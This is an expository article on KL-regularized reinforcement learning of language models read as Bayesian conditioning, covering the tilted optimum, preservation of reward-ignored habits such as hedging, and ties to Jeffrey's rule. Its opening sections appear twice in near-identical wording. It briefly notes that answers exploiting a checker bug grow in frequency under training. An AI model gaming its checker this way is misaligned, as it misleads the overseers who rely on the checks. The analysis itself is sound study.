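# What Bayesian conditioning on reward preserves from a pretrained language model, and what it shifts

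## How a reward changes what a pretrained language model says

Reinforcement learning is usually one of the last stages in building an AI assistant. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue human text, have it write answers to prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score depends on only some properties of an answer, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a reader would prefer it to another answer. Answers also differ in length, in tone, in how firmly they put doubtful claims, and in whether they open with a compliment. How training affects these properties is partly a mathematical question, because a widely used version of this training has an exact ideal solution in the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

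### The model before the reward

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for each prompt the model defines a distribution over complete answers. Pretraining sets the probabilities by imitation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes it as adjusting the model's parameters to make a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, as probable as possible.

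By imitating human text on that scale, a model learns people's habits as well as facts and grammar. For example, people who give advice soften claims they are unsure of, apologise before bad news, and thank each other for good questions. A *convention* is a regular habit of expression or conduct that a model took over from human text. Models learned to hedge this way, without any engineer choosing hedging as a training goal. A convention's frequency is the proportion of a model's answers that contain it. If 70 of every 100 answers a model gives to a medical question contain a hedge, hedging has a frequency of 70 percent on that prompt, and later training can change that frequency or leave it alone. Korbak discusses at length the undesirable content that models learn from human text, such as insults, falsehoods and leaked private data, but also holds that internet text carries "a wealth of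 information about implicit human preferences".

The *reference policy*, π₀, is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole answer. Developers tend to fine-tune the pretrained model on sample conversations first, so π₀ is often not the raw pretrained model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes π₀ as encoding both fluency and instruction-following.

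The *reward* is a number r(y) that training assigns to an answer y. Two common sources are preference judgments and automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or an AI in their place) compare pairs of texts, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which text they prefer. Its score is the reward. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead use an automatic check. They train on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and an answer earns 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of training, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes differ only in where the reward comes from.

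### The objective and its exact solution

Training that chased reward alone could carry the model anywhere, so the usual objective charges for distance. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

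J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL coefficient* β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence from the pretrained model. At β = 0.1, a policy with one more unit of divergence needs 0.1 more reward to reach the same score. Training code normally computes the penalty token by token, but Zhang (2026) shows in *Beyond the Last Loop* that the token penalties add up, on average, to the divergence between distributions over whole answers, so one can treat each answer as a single choice.

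Which policy is best? Zhang's proof takes four steps. First, write down a candidate. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(πᵦ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Third, put this expression into the objective in place of r(y). The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

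J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

Fourth, look at what depends on π. The first term does not. The second is a divergence with a minus sign in front, so it is at best zero, and it reaches zero only if π equals πᵦ. The candidate is the optimum, and no other policy ties with it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, makes a point of how little this takes: the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. (Fan gets to the same place with derivatives and a Lagrange multiplier.)

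The operation is called *exponential tilting*, and πᵦ is called the *ideal posterior*. It is a "posterior" under the Bayesian reading, and it is "ideal" because the proof allows π to be any distribution, while real training is limited to distributions that the network can represent and the optimizer can find.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a wrong one, a right one with a hedge, and a right one without a hedge. An automatic check gives each right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 0.

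| β | Wrong | Right, hedged | Right, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 57.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 73.0% | 24.3% |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

### What happens as β grows or shrinks

When β is large, the exponent r(y)/β is close to zero for every answer, so every multiplier is close to one and the reference policy is almost unchanged. As β shrinks, the multipliers differ more. If an answer's reward is below the maximum by some gap, its probability relative to the best answers is divided by exp(gap/β), which grows without bound as β approaches zero, so its share goes to zero. The best answers all have the same multiplier, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other. This is why the ratio of hedged to flat answers in the table stays at three to one.

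Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compare this to a physical system, with β as temperature and negative reward as energy. Cooling the system concentrates probability in the lowest-energy states, which are the answers with the highest reward. For a pass/fail reward, Kruszewski and colleagues say that as β approaches zero, the result is the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out. Zhang adds that, of all the policies that always earn the top reward, this one is closest to the original model. The ideal policy's average reward never falls as β shrinks. Zhang shows that it rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so it stops rising once all the remaining answers have the same reward.

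The tilt multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. But language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, and a small β can make a tiny probability large. Zhang trains with β = 0.01 and rewards of 0 and 1. Taken at face value (the training algorithm also rescales the rewards), those settings multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. An answer that the reference policy would give once in a billion tries could become the usual one.

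For any positive β, however small, the best policy is unique and keeps the three-to-one ratio. At β = 0 the ratio is no longer guaranteed, because the objective is only the average reward and every distribution over the top-scoring answers maximizes it. In the example, a policy can get an average reward of 1 whether it always gives the hedged answer or never does. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, the optimizer and random sampling. Kruszewski and colleagues report that some developers train at β = 0, and remark that no safeguard for diversity then remains.

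Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from a problem they call distribution collapse. If a single text has the highest reward, the best policy without a KL penalty produces only that text. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Someone who thinks of the model as a decision-maker may see no problem with this, since the model should give the best answer whenever there is one, and a developer who wants ten different drafts can write variety into the reward. Korbak and colleagues answer that a full distribution makes it possible to measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Korbak's thesis gives a reason that seems weightier to me, though it supports caution more than variety. Developers can never be sure that they have the right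 reward, and staying near the distribution of human text limits the damage if they have the wrong one. How useful the penalty for moving away from that distribution is therefore depends on how much one trusts the reward.

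## How a reward changes what a pretrained language model says

Reinforcement learning is usually one of the last stages in building an AI assistant. Developers start from a language model that has learned to continue human text, have it write answers to prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score depends on only some properties of an answer, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a reader would prefer it to another answer. Answers also differ in ways the score may not measure, such as their length, their tone, how confidently they state uncertain claims, and whether they open with a compliment. How training affects these other properties is partly a mathematical question, because a widely used version of this training has an exact ideal solution. That solution has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities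 in light of evidence.

### The model before the reward

Given a prompt and the answer so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a distribution over complete answers for each prompt. Pretraining sets these probabilities by imitation. It adjusts the model's parameters to make a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, as probable as possible (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

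A model that imitates text on that scale picks up people's habits as well as facts and grammar. People who give advice soften the claims they are unsure of. They apologise before bad news and thank each other for good questions. A *convention* is a regular habit of expression or conduct that a model picked up from human text. Hedging is a convention because it came from the text, and no engineer chose it as a goal of pretraining. We can measure a convention by how often it appears in the model's answers. If 70 of every 100 answers to a medical question contain a hedge, hedging has a frequency of 70 percent on that prompt, and later training can change or preserve that frequency. Korbak lists the bad things models pick up from text (insults, falsehoods, leaked private data) but also holds that internet text carries "a wealth of information about implicit human preferences".

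The model that enters reinforcement learning is called the *reference policy*, written π₀. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole answer. Developers often fine-tune the pretrained model on sample conversations before this stage, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists instruction-following as well as fluency among the things the reference policy encodes.

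The *reward* is a number r(y) that training assigns to an answer y. It commonly comes from either a learned model or an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which text they prefer. Its score is the reward. An AI can also compare the texts in place of people. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use an automatic check. They train on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of training, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes differ only in where the reward comes from.

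### The objective and its exact solution

Training that chased reward alone could carry the model anywhere, so the usual objective charges for distance. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

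J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL coefficient* β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the pretrained model. At β = 0.1, a policy with one more unit of divergence needs 0.1 more reward to score equally well overall. Training code often computes the penalty token by token, but *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the token penalties add up, on average, to the divergence between distributions over whole answers, so we can treat each answer as a single choice.

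Which policy is best? Zhang gives a proof in four steps. First, write down a candidate. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(πᵦ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Third, put this expression into the objective in place of r(y). The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

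J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

Fourth, only the second term depends on π. It is a divergence with a minus sign in front, so it is at most zero, and it equals zero only if π equals πᵦ. The candidate πᵦ is therefore the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, emphasizes that the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions.

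Multiplying by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalizing is called *exponential tilting*, and the result πᵦ is called the *ideal posterior*. It is ideal because the proof allows π to be any distribution, while real training can only produce distributions that the network can represent and the optimizer can find.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a wrong one, a right one with a hedge, and a right one without a hedge. An automatic check gives each right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 0.

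| β | Wrong | Right, hedged | Right, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 57.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 73.0% | 24.3% |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

### Strong and weak penalties

When β is large, the exponent r(y)/β is close to zero for every answer, so every multiplier is close to one and the reference policy is almost unchanged. If an answer's reward is below the maximum by some gap, its probability relative to the best answers falls by a factor of exp(gap/β). This factor grows without bound as β shrinks toward zero, so the answer's probability goes to zero. The best answers all have the same multiplier, so their proportions relative to each other don't change. This is why hedged and flat answers stay at three to one in the example.

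Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compare this to a physical system in which β is the temperature and negative reward is the energy. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability in the states with the lowest energy, which here are the outputs with the highest reward. For a pass/fail reward, Kruszewski and colleagues describe the low-temperature limit as the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out. Zhang adds that, of all the policies that always earn the top reward, this one is closest to the original model.

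The tilt only multiplies probabilities, so an answer with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero. This limit matters less because language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, and a small β can increase that probability greatly. Zhang trains with β = 0.01 and rewards of 0 and 1. Ignoring the training algorithm's rescaling of rewards, those settings multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. If the reference policy found the right answer once in a billion tries, the ideal posterior would give it practically every time.

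When β is exactly zero, the objective is just the average reward, so every distribution over the top-scoring answers is equally good. In the example, a policy that always gives the hedged answer has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that always gives the flat one. Which policy training produces depends on the starting point, the optimizer and chance in sampling. By contrast, for any positive β, however small, the best policy is unique and keeps the three-to-one ratio. Kruszewski and colleagues report that some developers do train at β = 0.

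In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start from a problem they call distribution collapse. If a single text has the highest reward, the best policy without a KL penalty produces only that text. They stress that the best policy would still repeat a single text endlessly even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues favor keeping a full distribution over outputs because it makes it possible to measure a model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor. Someone who thinks of the model as a decision-maker may disagree, on the grounds that it should give the best answer whenever there is one and that a developer who wants ten different drafts can reward variety. Korbak's thesis gives a stronger reason, though it supports caution more than variety. Developers can never be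 certain that they have the right reward, and staying near the distribution of human text limits how strangely a model can behave if the reward is wrong. The value of the penalty therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts the reward.

### Why this counts as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis holds), then renormalizes. Exponential tilting has the same form, with the reference policy in place of the prior, exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood, and Z as the normalizing constant.

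Korbak and colleagues turn the resemblance into an actual application of Bayes' rule. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimal", and define the probability that O = 1 given a text y as exp(r(y)), setting β to 1 for simplicity. For this to be a probability, the reward must never exceed zero. If rewards have a ceiling, subtracting a large enough constant from all of them meets this requirement without changing the tilted distribution. Conditioning the reference policy on O = 1 then gives the ideal posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the model's own distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

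KL-penalized training is a form of variational inference, a standard method statisticians use when they cannot compute a posterior. They pick a manageable family of distributions and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. KL-penalized training does the same search because, as the third step of the proof shows, raising J(π) is the same as lowering KL(π ‖ πᵦ).

All of the mathematics was known before 2022, and Korbak and colleagues contributed its interpretation for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which goes through the proof line by line, points out that researchers in "control as inference", which treats decision-making as a problem in probability, already had the result. Dymetman traces the exponential form through statistical physics and control theory of the 2000s, and judges that the literature on language models largely rediscovered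 it.

The evidence in this reading is odd because it is assumed, not observed. When a doctor updates on a blood test, the result is a real observation, and the likelihood describes how often sick and healthy people produce such results, which someone could check against records. In reward training, O = 1 is an assumption, and whoever designs the reward determines the likelihood. If a reward model scores flattering answers higher, then flattery counts as a sign of optimality by stipulation, and the conditioning works just as it would with a real observation. Fan marks the difference by using the term "pseudo-likelihood" and calling the result a generalized Bayes posterior.

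The strength of the evidence is also a choice. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same observation had been made twice. Song and Zhu use a procedure that does something similar. After each round of training, the new model becomes the reference for the next, so m ideal rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/m. Applying Bayes' rule m times to the same data would normally be a mistake, but it isn't one here because no fact determines how much weight the evidence should have.

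Training with a pass/fail check and a β near zero comes closest to ordinary conditioning. The ideal posterior is then close to the reference policy conditioned on the answer passing, and one can check whether an answer passes. Even so, the posterior gives the probability of producing an answer, not anyone's confidence that the answer is true.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

According to Korbak and colleagues, the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it splits alignment into two problems, modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution. For example, a developer who wants an assistant that never curses might define a target that gives zero probability to texts with curses and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. Inference means producing samples from that target, or from a distribution close to it. One method is reinforcement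 learning, and another is to leave the model unchanged and discard its outputs until one is acceptable.

If training makes an assistant more flattering, the target may have called for flattery, in which case the reward needs repair, or the target may have been fine and the optimizer missed it. The assistant's behavior alone doesn't show which happened. Some miss is expected because the posterior can be something no network of the given design can represent. Fan states that the equivalence concerns the target and does not imply that practical algorithms reach it. Korbak likewise separates the theorem that the optimum is a conditioned version of the base model from the stronger hypothesis that models trained in practice are best understood as conditioned versions.

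Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework, though the formula for the optimum holds either way. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, and that generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence but is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to reward maximization with the term. They conclude that these results come from the divergence.

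They acknowledge that their analysis takes the reward model as given, though it is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model under optimization can exploit its errors. The people who make the comparisons also disagree with one another. In two well-known projects, pairs of annotators agreed 68 and 72 percent of the time. The Bayesian view also gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also wrote that it did not account for Anthropic researchers' 2022 finding that average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

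The formula may do better on this last point than they allowed. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence, which is linear in the square root of the divergence, as it should be. But this relationship holds across ideal posteriors at different values of β, and a training run at a single β need not pass through them.

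## What stays the same among answers that earn equal reward

The ratio of hedged to unhedged correct answers stayed at three to one under exponential tilting because both kinds earned equal reward. The same argument applies to whole groups of answers and to any feature besides hedging.

### The preservation theorem

Suppose an answer's reward depends only on a property T, such as whether the answer is correct when an automatic check grades a sum. Then for each prompt, the ideal posterior and the reference policy have the same distribution over answers given T. Among answers with the same value of T, length, tone, hedging and every other feature keep the distribution they had under the reference policy.

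The proof takes two lines. Write ρ(t) for the reward of answers with T = t. The tilt gives the probability of one such answer, and adding up over all of them gives the probability of the group:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(ρ(t)/β) / Z and πᵦ(t) = π₀(t) · exp(ρ(t)/β) / Z

Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels everything that training introduced:

πᵦ(y | t) = πᵦ(y) / πᵦ(t) = π₀(y) / π₀(t) = π₀(y | t)

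Any procedure that multiplies probabilities by a factor depending only on T has the same property, whether or not the factor is exponential. Discarding wrong answers and drawing again is a simple example. With the exponential factor, if two possible answers have different rewards, their ratio changes by a factor of exp(difference/β), so equal reward is both necessary and sufficient for the ratio to stay the same.

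In one example, the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time and hedges 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is about 0.455, so exp(1/β) = 9.

| Answer | Reference policy | Multiplier | Ideal posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 10% | 9 | 21.4% |
| Correct, plain | 30% | 9 | 64.3% |
| Wrong, hedged | 30% | 1 | 7.1% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 1 | 7.1% |

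The tilt raises accuracy from 40% to 85.7%. Both before and after it, a quarter of correct answers and half of wrong answers contain a hedge. Overall hedging still falls from 40% to 28.6%, because more of the answers are now correct and correct answers are less likely to contain a hedge.

The theorem also applies to undesirable behavior. If one in a hundred passing answers passes only by exploiting a bug in the checker, that proportion stays the same after the tilt. But because passing answers are now more than twice as common, answers that use the exploit are too.

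### Why the penalty keeps the mix in place

The proof shows that the mix survives without saying much about why. The reason is in the KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = divergence between the shares of T + average over t of KL(π(· | t) ‖ π₀(· | t))

The first part of the divergence measures how far the policy has changed the proportions of correct and wrong answers. The second measures how far it has changed the relative probabilities of answers within each group. Both changes incur the penalty, but only changing the proportions can increase reward, because reward depends only on T. The best policy therefore keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, which makes the second part zero.

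For a pass/fail reward, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the remaining cost exactly. If the reference policy passes with probability A and the new policy with probability μ, the divergence of the ideal posterior is

μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

This expression has no term for hedging. In the example, A is 0.4 and μ is 0.857, so the divergence is 0.448. A policy with the same accuracy that never hedges earns the same reward, but its divergence is 0.794. At this β, the extra divergence adds a penalty equal to 0.157 of reward, as much as losing almost 16 percentage points of accuracy.

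Dymetman proves a more general result in the note on exponential families. Of all distributions with a given average reward, the tilted one is closest to the starting distribution. A developer who wanted 85.7% accuracy on this prompt with as little other change as possible would get the distribution in the table above.

All this depends on correct answers receiving equal scores, and some training methods score them unequally. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a correct answer in its prompt, and training moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the ideal solution for a version with a KL penalty. The solution is again a tilt of the base model, but the exponent is the average of log(π₀(y | demonstration)/π₀(y)),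 divided by 1 + β, instead of the reward, so training favors answers that resemble the demonstrations.

If most correct answers are plain, most demonstrations will be plain too, and plain answers will tend to score higher. If their average score is one unit higher and β is 1, the ratio of plain to hedged correct answers rises from 3 to about 4.9, whereas the reward tilt would have left it at 3. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 100 possible actions, where the half that earned the reward lay in two separate regions. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, kept both regions at every positive β. Self-distillation settled on whichever region the base distribution slightly favored, at every β.

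### The same property in theories of belief

Philosophers studied this kind of update decades before anyone applied it to language models. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey objected to the usual account of learning, in which a person becomes certain of some evidence and conditions on it, because often there is no such evidence to state. He borrowed an example from Diaconis and Zabell (1982). You hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare, and you know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. The voice raises your confidence that it is Gielgud from about 50% to about 90%, but you couldn't say which features of the sound convinced you.

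Your opinion about whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh depends on whether you think he is Olivier or Gielgud. The sound changes how probable each actor is, but it gives you no reason to change your opinion conditional on either one. Jeffrey's rule keeps both conditional opinions and reweights them by the actors' new probabilities. The requirement that conditional opinions stay fixed is called *rigidity*, and Jeffrey shows that it is necessary and sufficient for his rule.

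The ideal posterior is rigid on T by the preservation theorem, so Jeffrey's rule gives the new rate of hedging. 85.7% of answers are correct and a quarter of those are hedged, while 14.3% are wrong and half of those are hedged, so 28.6% of all answers are hedged.

For the ideal posterior, rigidity follows from the form of the reward, but a listener has to judge whether it holds. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* notes that Jeffrey denied that it holds in general, and philosophers still argue over when it does. Jonathan Weisberg gives the example of a jelly bean that looks red in a room that later turns out to have red-tinted light. He argues that this discovery should undermine the belief that the bean is red, but rigidity prevents it from doing so. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) describes this argument as resting on the strong assumption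 that every later probability in the example is rigid with respect to whether the bean is actually red.

Jeffrey's rule and KL-regularized training also differ in whether minimum change is the reason for the update's form. Diaconis and Zabell, among others, showed that Jeffrey's rule yields the distribution closest to the old one, in several senses of "close", given the new probabilities of the groups. Jeffrey found this interesting but denied that it justified the rule, which he thought needed only rigidity and the ordinary laws of probability. In KL-regularized training, closeness is the reason, since developers penalize distance from the old distribution.

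The resemblance to training is exact in a version of Jeffrey's rule that Hartry Field proposed in 1978. Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that Field replaced the new probability of each group with an exponential multiplier, whose exponent was meant to capture the direct effect of an experience. Replacing that exponent with reward/β gives exponential tilting (a constant shift in the exponents cancels out).

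Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that under Field's reading, repeating the same experience would push a person toward certainty, which is strange if they are only looking at the same thing again in the same dim light. Reward training has this effect if the tilted model becomes the reference for another round. In the example, accuracy rises from 40% to 85.7% after one round and 98.2% after two, and overall hedging approaches 25%.

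Wagner mainly asks whether the order of two updates matters. It can matter if each update sets new probabilities for its groups, but not if each applies fixed multipliers. So tilting for correctness and then for politeness, at fixed values of β, gives the same ideal posterior as tilting in the reverse order. If a developer instead trains to a target of 90% correct and then to one of 90% polite, the result may depend on the order. The second tilt can also change the rate of hedging among correct answers, because politeness now affects reward too and polite answers may contain more hedging.

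### Ignored features and independent features

A feature is *reward-ignored* if changing it alone leaves the reward unchanged. It is *reward-independent* if it is statistically unrelated to reward among the reference policy's answers to a prompt. Hedging in the example is reward-ignored because the checker tests only the result of the sum, but it isn't reward-independent because wrong answers contain hedging twice as often as correct ones.

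A feature's overall share is guaranteed to stay the same only if the feature is independent of the reward. Suppose 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers use British spelling. By the theorem, both figures stay at 20%, so the overall figure is 20% however the balance between correct and wrong answers changes. For hedging, the two figures are 25% and 50%, so the overall figure changes with the balance. How far it moves depends on how the feature and the reward vary together across the reference policy's answers.

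The two properties also require different tests. A developer can test whether a reward ignores hedging by adding or deleting a hedge and scoring the answer again, or by reading the checker's code. Testing whether hedging is independent of reward requires sampling answers from the reference policy and comparing the hedging rates of high-scoring and low-scoring ones, and the result may differ for another model or prompt. In the example, training changes the hedging rate by more than 11 percentage points even though the checker ignores hedges.

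Learned reward models tend to give almost every answer its own score, so a group of answers with exactly equal reward may contain only one answer. The theorem then holds trivially, because a single answer always has 100% of its group's probability. Jeffrey noticed that his rule likewise always applies if one divides the possibilities finely enough, but that to use the finest division is "simply to start over from scratch".

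A more useful version of the theorem here is approximate. If rewards within a group differ by at most δ, the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers in the group changes by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Suppose a reward model scores plain answers 0.1 higher than hedged ones of the same correctness. At β = 0.455, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.25, and the hedged share of correct answers falls from 25% to about 21%. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and hedging almost disappears. A difference too small to notice in the scores can therefore nearly eliminate a convention if the penalty is weak enough. The exact theorem is most informative for pass/fail checks because they give large groups of answers exactly the same reward.

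### What a hedge indicates afterwards

Under the theorem, the share of correct answers that are hedged stays the same, but the share of hedged answers that are correct can change, and the second is usually what a reader wants to know. It rises from 25% in the reference policy (10 of every 40 hedged answers) to 75% in the ideal posterior. The share of plain answers that are correct rises from 50% to 90%.

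So hedged answers like "I think it's 12" make up exactly the same share of correct answers as before, but a hedged answer used to be probably wrong and is now probably right. Someone who had learned from the old model to distrust hedged answers would now distrust too many of them.

After the tilt, correct answers still contain a hedge half as often as wrong ones, so a hedge still halves the odds that an answer is correct. In the reference policy those odds are 2 to 3 overall and 1 to 3 for hedged answers, and in the ideal posterior they are 6 to 1 overall and 3 to 1 for hedged answers. A hedge is therefore as good a sign of relative reliability as before, but a reader has to interpret it against a higher overall accuracy.

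### Each prompt separately

The ideal posterior is defined separately for each prompt, so averages over many prompts can change even if the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers stay the same within each prompt. For example, users might send two prompts equally often, and conditioning might apply the same factor of 9 to the correct answers to both.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Pooled |
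|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Correct, after | 98.8% | 50% | 74.4% |
| Hedged share of correct answers, before | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Hedged share of correct answers, after | 10% | 60% | 26.8% |

The model hedges more on prompt B, perhaps because it is harder. Before the tilt, prompt B supplied only a tenth of all the correct answers. Afterwards it supplies about a third. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled column would see hedging among correct answers rise from 15% to about 27%, and might go looking for a reward that favors hedging. There isn't one. (As β approaches zero the pooled figure approaches 35%, the plain average of 10% and 60%.)

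The same β has such different effects because the normalizing constant Z depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 when starting from 10%, a β of 0.45 from 50%, and no tilt at all from 90%. He suggests that developers think in terms of a target pass rate instead, because β alone is a poor guide to the resulting model.

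Some objectives deliberately put different pressure on different prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study a reward for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that the ideal policy is still an exponential tilt, but with an effective β that differs by prompt:

effective β = β / (k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹)

Here p* is the ideal policy's success rate on that prompt. Prompts that the model already handles well get a larger effective β, so the reward puts less pressure on them. Since this effective β is the same for all answers to a given prompt, the preservation theorem still applies within each prompt.

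The pooled rate of hedging among correct answers does change, although neither prompt's own rate does. Solving the equation of Matrenok and colleagues for the two prompts with k = 2 leaves prompt B at 50% correct but takes prompt A only to 92.6%, compared with 98.8% under the ordinary objective. The pooled rate of hedging is then 27.5%. It differs between the reference policy and each of the two objectives because the proportion of correct answers that come from each prompt differs.

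A test of preservation should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, or at least give each prompt a fixed weight. A real network also uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on prompt A can change its answers to prompt B. The ideal solution doesn't have this spillover, so the theorem can't predict it.

### Tokens and whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and the theorem is about complete answers. The two levels can look quite different. Summing the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin in a given way yields the ideal posterior's probability for the next token a after a partial answer s:

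πᵦ(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · W(s, a) / W(s)

W(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible completions of s, and W(s, a) is the same average after a is added to s. Each token's probability changes according to the rewards of the answers it tends to lead to. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) takes a similar approach to planning problems. It starts from a tilted distribution over entire trajectories and arrives at a step-by-step objective with an action-value function, which scores an action by what is likely to follow from it.

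Suppose the model sometimes opens an answer with a hedge, as in "I think it's 12". It generates the hedge before the number. Answers that open this way are correct 25% of the time, so their average multiplier is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. The average is 5 for plain openings and 4.2 over all answers. Training therefore lowers the probability of opening with a hedge from 40% to 40% × 3/4.2, or 28.6%, even though the checker ignores those words.

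Now suppose the hedge comes at the end, as in "It's 12, I think". Once the model has written the number, the reward is fixed, so every continuation has the same multiplier. The probability of adding "I think" therefore stays at 25% after a correct number and 50% after a wrong one. Overall hedging still falls to 28.6%, but only because the model gives correct numbers more often.

A researcher comparing next-token probabilities before and after training would thus see hedging change in one case but not the other, even though the distribution of correctness and hedging over whole answers is the same in both. Changed token probabilities alone are not evidence against preservation. The comparison has to hold fixed everything that determines the reward, which usually isn't possible at an early token because the rest of the answer hasn't been written yet.

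Writing token by token also limits which distributions a model can represent. Dymetman constructs a case with three symbols and sequences of three tokens, in which a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle token, not the first, so the policy cannot exclude the failing sequences while keeping the nine passing ones in their original proportions. The policy under this restriction that best covers the ideal target, by one standard measure, passes only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference policy.

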